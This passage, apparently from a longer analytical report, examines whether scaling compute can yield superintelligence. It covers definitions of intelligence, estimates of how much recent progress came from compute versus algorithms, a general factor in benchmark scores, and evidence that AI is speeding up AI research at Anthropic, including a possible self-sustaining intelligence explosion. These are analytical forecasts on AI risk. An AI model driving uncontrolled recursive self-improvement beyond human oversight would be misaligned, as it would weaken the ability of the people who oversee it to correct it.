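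Chollet's own measure is more sophisticated than this ratio, and he doesn't use it to rule out progress. He says he isn't trying to give the "one true" definition and sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper limit. He also proposed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The only prior knowledge its puzzles require is the kind people seem to be born with, such as that objects don't suddenly vanish. A scaled-up model can pass or fail such a test. If a larger model with the same built-in knowledge and training data learned new puzzles from fewer examples, it would be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A sceptic could still reject a particular high score, but would need evidence that the developer had trained the model on similar puzzles.

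The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This middle position is reasonable, because a slow learner that already had the skills of every profession could transform medicine, while a very fast learner with no medical knowledge could not do so yet. Calling only the fast learner intelligent doesn't make the slow one any less useful or dangerous.

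### Ability and the survival of the fittest

The best reply to the charge that the claim is empty is that an ability is a disposition, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A general can be brilliant without ever fighting, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On this view, a system's intelligence is different from its record of success, so the first can explain the second without circularity. Philosophers of biology have examined the same reply in detail because evolutionary theory faces a very similar charge.

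The charge concerns the phrase "survival of the fittest", which Herbert Spencer coined. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains, critics have long complained that biologists define the fittest organisms as those that leave the most offspring. By that definition, "the fittest leave the most offspring" means only that those with the most offspring have the most offspring. Some biologists did define fitness this way, including C. H. Waddington in 1968.

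Fitness could instead be defined as how well an organism solves the "design problems" that its environment poses. But biologists have no complete list of these problems, and if solving them all just means leaving descendants, the definition is circular again. Definitions of superintelligence that refer to "domains of interest" have a similar weakness. Without a list of domains, a defender of the claim can decide after each failure that the domain was not of interest.

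Susan Mills and John Beatty offered a more influential solution in 1979 by defining fitness as a propensity. In a simple version, one organism is fitter than another in a given environment if it has more than an even chance of leaving more offspring. By this definition, a healthy bird was still fit even if lightning killed it before it bred. The theory then predicts reproductive success only with some probability, which removes the original tautology, according to the encyclopedia entry.

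The propensity reply, when applied to intelligence, explains why Stalin's career doesn't settle how intelligent he was. But it leaves some sentences nearly empty. If "fitter" means "likely to leave more offspring", then "fitter organisms are likely to leave more offspring" still cannot be false. The informative claims are about particular organisms, such as that dark moths are fitter than pale ones on dark trees. Likewise, "a highly able system will probably reach its goals" is nearly empty, but the claim that a particular model has a high ability to reach goals is informative because it could be wrong.

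Propensities also explain less than they seem to, and XiXiDu's complaint is justified to this extent. *fitness as a function* notes that a propensity to dissolve at best points to an explanation of why something dissolves. A chemist who wants to know why sugar dissolves in water has to study the molecules. Similarly, a researcher who attributes a model's proof to its high intelligence still has to find out what the model learned and how it used that knowledge.

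Biologists also had trouble stating exactly which propensity they meant. Suppose each member of one family line has two offspring every year, while members of another have one and three in alternate years. Both lines average two, but over two years the first multiplies by four and the second by only three, so the definition has to account for variation. Other cases require further corrections, and in some, greater variation is an advantage. The philosopher Robert Brandon's formula included a placeholder that biologists can fill in only after examining the case.

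The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that the list of corrections may be endless. The definition would then be a collection of separate measures, and choosing among them often requires assuming what the theory was supposed to explain, so the theory again risks being trivial. In 2013, Pence and Ramsey proposed a single formula based on the long-run growth of all an organism's possible lines of descent. The entry calls it promising, but the formula gives a stable value only under certain conditions.

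Defining intelligence requires similar choices about tasks, weights, time limits and tools. If researchers make these choices after seeing which system succeeded, "ability" again becomes a name for success. They can avoid this by ranking several models on one set of tasks, with equal compute and tools, and then predicting how the models will rank on a different kind of task. If the prediction holds, the ability they measured explains more than the original results. If the highest-ranked models do no better than the others on the new tasks, researchers have little reason to credit them with a general ability.

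The comparison with biology is limited because biologists can catch moths and count their offspring, but nobody has a superintelligence to test. Any evidence that scaling will produce one has to come from existing models and how they changed as developers added compute.

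## How much recent progress is owed to scale

When developers train a new model with more compute, they usually also change the design, the training data, the later stages of training and the software around the model. Supporters of scaling can therefore attribute the last few years of progress to growing budgets, while critics can attribute it to a series of inventions that happened to be expensive. Several research groups have tried to estimate how much each contributed, and their answers differ enormously.

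### Dividing up effective compute

Genewein and colleagues give yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. Because these factors multiply, we can compare them by counting the doublings each one supplies. Hardware supplies 0.58 doublings of effective compute a year, spending 1.32 and algorithms 1.58, for a total of 3.49. Physical compute, which combines hardware and spending, therefore accounts for about 55% of the growth, and most of that comes from spending. If investors held their budgets constant, physical compute would grow by 0.58 doublings a year instead of 1.91.

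The result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate a gain of about sixfold a year, which would cut physical compute's share of recent progress to 42%. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability scale. They then measured how much capability rose with compute within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe. They credited the improvement among leading models that compute did not explain to better algorithms and data.

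On their scale, ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points, and better algorithms added about 0.30 points a year. A year of better algorithms was therefore worth about six times as much compute (10^(0.30/0.39)). But the estimate of what compute adds rests on only twelve models. When each model family is taken separately, the yearly gain is fourfold for one, fivefold for another and twentyfold for the newest, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

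The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of ability, the paper measures how fast the least training compute used to reach it fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median decline was a factor of 16 per year, and a weighted average was a factor of 60. For the following year, the author expected a factor of about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

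MIRI's method measures how little compute developers need to match an existing ability, which is easier than extending the frontier. For example, a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, a technique called distillation, and leave the large model's compute out of the count. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of the compute used to train that model. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes a similar warning that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones.

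Small samples can also produce absurd estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, algorithms would become 5¹², or about 240 million, times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's author's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

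| Yearly gain from algorithms | Origin of the figure | Physical compute's share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no gain) | Ho and colleagues, low end | 100% |
| 3 | Genewein and colleagues | 55% |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 42% |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 36% |
| 20 | MIRI, expectation for the next year | 31% |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 24% |

Physical compute could therefore account for between a quarter and all of the growth. These figures are also circular in the same way as effective compute, because researchers infer efficiency from performance.

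### Inventions that pay off at scale

The table treats compute and algorithms as separate contributions, but an invention may improve efficiency more when more compute is used. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing inventions from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most individual changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTM networks to the transformer, made small models 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that efficiency across the whole field rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

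Much of the gap disappears if the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Their curves, extended to 2023 training budgets and combined with other estimates, imply a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's advice on balancing model size and the amount of training text to Chinchilla's accounts for a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

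When an invention works this way, there is no single correct split between scale and method. Suppose a new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ operations and 100 times as efficient at 10²⁴. A developer who moves from the old method at 10²⁰ operations to the new method at 10²⁴ gains a factor of a million in effective compute. If the method changes first, it accounts for a factor of 10 and the added compute for the other 100,000. If compute grows first, it accounts for a factor of 10,000 and the method for the other 100. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute's share of the gain is 83% in the first case and 67% in the second, although the developer starts and ends with the same models.

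The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, seem to become 63% more efficient every year when Gundlach and colleagues compare them with LSTMs on growing compute budgets. Compared with ordinary transformers, they are twice as efficient at every budget, so their rate of progress is zero. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes a similar problem with performance targets in image recognition. Most of the credit goes to compute if the target is easy, because older methods soon reach it on a larger budget, and nearly all of it goes to algorithms if the target is hard.

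The largest model in the experiments behind the 88% figure had only 29 million weights, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the LSTM curve to about 100,000 times the compute they used. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25%, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but nobody has trained an LSTM large enough to check the extrapolation.

If the result holds, supporters of scaling can credit scale with much of the progress that earlier studies attributed to a stream of new algorithms, because developers made that progress by training the transformer, a 2017 design, with ever larger budgets. The result gives less support to the strict claim that today's method will suffice, since someone who relied on scaling LSTMs in 2016 would have missed the transformer, which improves faster with scale.

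Better data may explain more of recent progress than better model recipes. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model recipes from different years with text collections from different years and trained each combination from scratch, with up to 10¹⁹ operations. Between 2019 and 2025, better text multiplied efficiency by 12 and better recipes by 3.7. Together they multiplied it by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two gains would give.

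Most of these collections are different selections from the same crawl of the web, so the gain came largely from better filtering, which is a change of method. Filtering may matter less at the frontier, because large models have enough capacity to absorb low-quality text. Patel and Han also think better designs were valuable mainly because they kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that wouldn't show up in a comparison of small runs.

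### A better model from a smaller run

Two OpenAI models released in 2025 show how much a change of method can achieve without a larger training run. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute* (2025). Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5's pre-training would have required 10²⁷ operations if it had continued that trend.

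On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 relied heavily on more pre-training, though OpenAI also had two years to improve its methods. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was slightly larger and came within months.

According to Epoch AI, reasoning training meant that a model could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Until 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new techniques, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now spend $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training.

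This advantage was temporary because post-training initially used so little compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts with a hundredth of pre-training's compute would match it in eight months, and tripling post-training compute from there would double the total. Developers also need suitable tasks and many test runs before they can scale post-training. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6.

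Work by Khatri and colleagues, cited by Epoch AI, shows that better reinforcement learning algorithms change how steeply results improve as developers add compute. Reasoning moves some of the cost from training to use. If a model costs $180 million less to train but each answer costs one cent more, the saving is gone after 18 billion answers. Genewein and colleagues report that the gains from spending more on each answer plateau early.

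OpenAI's total use of compute kept growing while the final training run shrank. Its spending on compute for research and development, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence that better models don't need ever larger training runs, but weak evidence that a developer with little compute could have built it.

The software around a trained model can also change its benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues warn that these scores often depend heavily on the prompt, the amount of inference compute and the harness, the program that connects a model to the test. If the same model scored 60% with one harness and 90% with another, a larger training run could not explain the difference. But one harness may lead the model to use more inference compute than the other, so the two scores alone wouldn't show how much of the gain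 came from better software design.

### When compute buys ideas

Finding better methods also takes compute, because researchers have to run experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most clever innovations would never have happened without cheaper computing, because nobody could have afforded the trial and error.

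This link between compute and ideas is central to the claim that scaling suffices because AI systems will find the missing methods. If AI systems can do the research, a developer can get more research done by running more copies, and the better methods they find make each copy more capable or cheaper to run. Whether this loop sustains itself depends on the returns to research, r, where doubling all the research ever done multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r.

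Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling takes a year. The next doubling requires twice as much research. If r is 1.5, the chips can now support 2.8 times as much research, so the doubling takes about eight and a half months. If r is 0.5, they can support only 1.4 times as much, so it takes about 17 months. Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1.

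Some existing estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it, and Epoch AI identifies two errors in them that have opposite effects. Many assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, so a true rate nearer tenfold would raise r. They also credit research with gains that developers may have obtained by training the same designs on larger budgets. Correcting this would lower r, because a loop running on a fixed stock of chips could not make those gains. Epoch AI's author now thinks a self-sustaining explosion is less likely than before, but still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year.

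Gundlach and colleagues add that inventions with large effects at scale may look unremarkable in small tests, so researchers who lack compute might not recognise them. Tom Reed told *Transformer* that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at finding new paradigms than at other research. That weakness would matter a great deal if one change of architecture supplied most of the past gain.

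Progress through better data may be easier to automate. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's observation that an automated researcher could select text in different ways, train a model on each selection and keep the methods that worked. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow such a process but not stop it.

### Faster research at Anthropic

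The most detailed evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026.

Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff still used the models mainly as assistants.

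These figures describe the change in pace, so they don't mean that compute no longer matters. If the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, which is 0.72, or about 38% of the current pace. The same mix of compute, data and human ideas as before could account for most of the rest.

The estimate is sensitive to where analysts place the start of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports an earlier calculation that Anthropic made when it released its model Mythos Preview in April 2026. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the start was placed at one earlier model, but by a factor of 4.28 if it was placed at the next model, because a single large jump then dominated the result.

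Progress has also sped up before without an AI research loop to explain it. Ho and colleagues found that capabilities across the field grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. They linked this to the arrival of reasoning models, although the speedup began several months before those models arrived. When they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38% of the time on average.

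Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* lists successive estimates of the research speedup at Anthropic: at least 1.5 times in the technical report for Opus 5.5, about 1.7 in the one for a Haiku model, and 1.9 from METR. METR's figure is higher than the Haiku one because it included models that Anthropic had not released, so the increase doesn't show that research sped up between the two estimates. Mowshowitz finds the overall evidence alarming and thinks full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

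Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR warned that the index may overstate improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Automating more of the research could speed up progress further. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but was not confident of this and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

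Evidence about individual productivity is even harder to interpret. Anthropic employees guessed in informal polls that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that this increase implies a researcher's output has more than doubled, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

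Controlled trials have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. With late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that returning participants took 18% less time and new ones 4% less, but both results were compatible with no effect. The trial may have missed the developers and tasks that benefited most, so the true gain could be larger. The programmers also used older models than Anthropic's staff did in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have since improved at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

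The evidence makes it likely that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but a self-sustaining loop would require more than an assistant that doubles the pace once. The faster research would have to produce better assistants that speed it up again, and the gains would have to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Experiments that would separate scale from method

Extending Patel and Han's design could answer the question about scale more directly. A developer would take the complete training method from a particular date, such as January 2024, including its data filtering and post-training, and use it unchanged to train a series of models, each with ten times the budget of the last. The developer would do the same with the 2026 method, then test all the models on new tasks with the same harness and inference compute.

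If the new method saved the same proportion of compute at every budget, scale and method would make separate, measurable contributions. If the saving grew with the budget, some of the progress would depend on both together and could not be credited to either alone. The old method's curve might also flatten below the ability that the new method reached, which would be evidence against the strict claim for the 2024 method.

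Such a test would be affordable at a scale well below the frontier. At $500 million for 10²⁶ operations, a run of 10²⁴ would cost about $5 million. It would still use 100,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs, although the results might not extend to the frontier.

A different experiment could test whether better AI accelerates AI research without more compute. A company could give two groups of researchers equal compute budgets for experiments and allow only one group to use AI. It could then compare the training methods they produced, and repeat the trial with each new generation of AI and the same compute budgets. If the AI-assisted group's lead grew faster with each generation, that would be good evidence of such acceleration.

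## Whether scaling raises one general ability or many separate ones

Hanson's comparison of intelligence to "betterness" left open whether more compute improves many abilities together or whether each one needs separate work. The answer depends partly on how closely abilities are related, in both people and models.

### A word for abilities that go together

The blogger Scott Alexander compares intelligence to strength in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). Saying that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping and so on. One word covers all these claims because they tend to be true or false together. The concept would be worthless if arm strength were unrelated to grip strength and neither helped in a fight. The word works less well for close comparisons,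 since Tyson might beat Arnold Schwarzenegger at boxing and lose to him at lifting.

Among people, intelligence passes this test about as well as strength does. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.72 between the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and 0.76 between the grip strength of a person's two hands. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise in perfect step, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) He expects a similar pattern in machines, because a bigger neural network, arranged more cleverly and trained on more data, should do better at many tasks. "Arranged more cleverly" allows for new methods, so his argument supports scaling in the broad sense. His evidence was that GPT-4 beat its two predecessors at both parts of the SAT, but any two abilities that improve over time would look related in three successive models.

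Chollet had argued in a 2017 essay that general intelligence does not exist. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. Someone who sees the first two tosses and predicts the third will be right in exactly four of the eight, whatever rule they follow. Chollet concluded that all intelligence is specialised, and that human intelligence is specialised for being human, just as an octopus's is for being an octopus.

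Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that the real world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. For example, after a thousand heads in a row, heads is the better bet. He ranked methods of prediction by how many kinds of pattern they can learn. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance suits only a coin with that bias. Laplace's rule of succession adapts to a coin with any bias. It gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails, so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67%. But it can't learn that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, whereas a person can and is more general in that sense.

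This answers the argument from the theorem, but it ranks very different systems only roughly. A person and a language model might each learn patterns that the other misses, and then neither would be more general. Chollet's other evidence, that AI systems were specialised in narrow tasks such as Go, was fair in 2017 but doesn't describe today's language models.

MIRI's more recent answer, *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. It agrees that intelligence is not one-dimensional and that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI, but points out that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence is not a single quantity either. This is a good argument that superintelligence is possible, but it is not evidence that scaling will produce it, because a system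 could need hundreds of separate improvements before it was that far ahead of people.

### The common factor in test scores

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among the people tested. In human samples, a general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

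Language models show the pattern more strongly than people do. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 models and 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and common sense. Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found one general factor, as did Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The largest component was weaker in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses a wider range of tests.

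| Study | Models | Tests | Differences explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About half |

These percentages are not directly comparable, partly because a short list of tests inflates them. If each of K tests has the same positive correlation r with every other, the first principal component explains a share of

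(1 + (K − 1)r)/K

If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component explains 60% of the variance with five tests and 52% with thirty. Even with five unrelated tests, it would explain 20%. A narrow choice of tests also inflates the figure, and Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that they included no tests of spatial ability.

According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three separate factors in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. But models that rank high on tests in one subject also tend to rank high in others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

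### Putting every model on one line

This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks, but few models have been tested on all of them, so the calculation links benchmarks through the models tested on more than one. If the same models score 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another, the second is harder, and a new model tested only on the second can still be compared with older ones.

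Each benchmark has a curve that gives the score to expect at each level of capability:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and an s of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 73%. If s were 0.3, the model at 160 would score 95%, and the benchmark would soon be too easy to separate leading models.

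| Model | Released | Index value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The values come from slightly different editions of the index. Epoch AI finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

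A steady rise in points doesn't mean a steady rise in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the distances between scores on both. Epoch AI could stretch the scale so that each point above 150 counted as two, and redraw the curves to match. The new index would predict every test score just as well, but recent progress would look twice as fast. Anyone who uses the index to argue that progress is speeding up or slowing down is relying partly on the curve shape Epoch AI chose.

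*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Notes from the Circus, makes the same objection to Altman's claim that intelligence is roughly the logarithm of resources. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell's argument that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller amounts, as lengths are. Test scores don't establish this. Equal steps on a scale can represent unequal differences. For example, geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and their scale puts diamond one step above corundum and corundum one step above topaz, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

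The objection is sound, but it affects claims about rates of improvement more than the claim that scaling is enough to produce superintelligence. Researchers can test whether a model beats experts at nearly every task without knowing how many units of intelligence it has.

### Strengths and weaknesses that one number hides

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject even a ranking by intelligence. They use an achievement definition but see no neutral way to list all the goals and environments or to weight them, so they treat intelligence as having an enormous number of dimensions. The Legg–Hutter score faces the same listing and weighting problem.

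Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike a human's. An image classifier might recognise thousands of objects but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. In their view, such an error doesn't prove that the system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is poor evidence that a model has the other abilities that usually accompany such a score in people. They expect AI to far exceed humans in many areas but remain worse in others, and consider this much more likely than superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

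The case for many separate abilities is strongest if those abilities correlate weakly, but on existing benchmarks they correlate strongly. However, factor analysis describes only how models differ from one another, so it cannot detect a weakness they all share. If every model scored zero on a test of tying shoelaces, the scores would not vary, and adding the test would not make the common factor look any weaker.

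Haznitrama and colleagues looked for such weaknesses with three tests from human neuropsychology. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for opening a box that cannot contain one. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 from pictures of the boxes alone, but 0.99 when it also received the same information as text. Eleven volunteers averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 on the picture versions, even though they had to remember their earlier moves while the models received a full record of theirs. The same researchers found the general factor that explained 75% of the differences among models, so a strong common factor can coexist with a weakness on a task people find easy.

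Overall scores can also hide differences between models. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes models that users rate almost equally but whose skills differ substantially. In Epoch AI's analysis, models score higher on the second-largest component if they do relatively well on tests of operating a computer and relatively poorly on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models rank highest on it and GPT-5 lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The component is only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's emphasis on models that carry out tasks for users.

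Results since then have also been uneven. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI corrected the test in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

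Progress on long tasks is harder to interpret. A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 214 minutes for GPT-5. It later reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the longest horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure. A 50% success rate is too low for most work. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task, and its odds of success double each time the task length halves. It would then have an 80% chance (odds of four to one) of completing a 4-hour task. If failures are independent, it would complete ten such tasks in a row about 11% of the time.

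This reliability is improving quickly. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon doubles about every 4.2 months. In METR's January figures, the 50% horizon doubled every 89 days, which would mean that reliability grows more slowly, but the two estimates cover different sets of models, and METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%. Other weaknesses have shrunk quickly too. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best standard score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could be right that some weakness will always remain, but a particular weakness has been a poor guide to what models will fail at a year later.

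### Why models' scores rise together

Among children aged four to fourteen, height, vocabulary and running speed correlate because all three increase with age, not because one ability lies behind them. Benchmark scores could also correlate because newer models do better on all of them. Krakauer found that release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the differences in model scores on each of his five benchmarks. When he removed this trend, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, as the formula above predicts for that correlation. Release date therefore explains only part of the common factor.

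Another part may come from size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models and concluded that the dominant factor found by standard factor analysis is largely a stand-in for model size. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which size influences several separate capabilities. The dominant factor disappeared, and the new model predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than the scaling-law method. This is encouraging for supporters of scaling, since size seems to raise many abilities together, but that doesn't make them one ability.

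Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's number of weights and its general factor score, so a linear relation with size accounts for only about 29% of the variance in scores (0.54²). Scores rose steeply with size up to about 10 billion weights and gradually above 30 billion. Some of the remaining variance probably reflects how much text each model was trained on, as with Chinchilla and Gopher.

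Developers also train similar networks on overlapping collections of internet text and try to do well on the same benchmarks. If every leading company pays for better training data in both law and programming, scores in the two fields will rise together even if neither helps the other. Separate abilities might also strengthen one another. Notes from the Circus describes a 2006 model by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate mental processes support one another's growth, so test scores become correlated even though no general ability underlies them. If programming practice improves a model's mathematics in this way, a developer gets much of the benefit of a single general ability even though none exists.

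Krakauer thinks the common factor is weakening as developers specialise. Its share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. With so few models, the fall could be chance. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and tests distinguish models less well when most score near the top. Once the common factor is removed, seven of the ten pairs of tests correlate negatively, which Krakauer reads as a sign of trade-offs between skills. But most of this negative correlation follows from how the common factor is removed. When five tests count almost equally towards it, subtracting it makes the remainders of the five scores sum to roughly zero, so the average correlation has to be about −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

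Epoch AI describes the two possibilities as a "deep" world, where developers can only raise one underlying ability, and a "contingent" world, where they must do unrelated work for each ability. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that developers have not trained them for, but outsiders don't know what was in the training data.

A developer could get around this by removing all of one field, such as organic chemistry, from the training text. It would train models of increasing size on what remained, then give each the same short textbook and exam on the missing subject. If larger models learned the subject much better, scale would be raising an ability that carries over to new fields. If they learned it no better, their broad gains elsewhere would probably depend on having data for each field.

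The developer could also measure how far training in one field carries over to another. It would give one copy of a model extra training in mathematics and another copy the same amount in law, then test both on law. If legal training raised the law score by 20 points and mathematical training raised it by 2, only a tenth of the benefit would carry over, and the developer would have to train the model in almost every field separately. If mathematical training raised it by 16, training in a few well-chosen fields might be enough. The result could change with model size, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison on larger models.

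## Whether more intelligence brings more power

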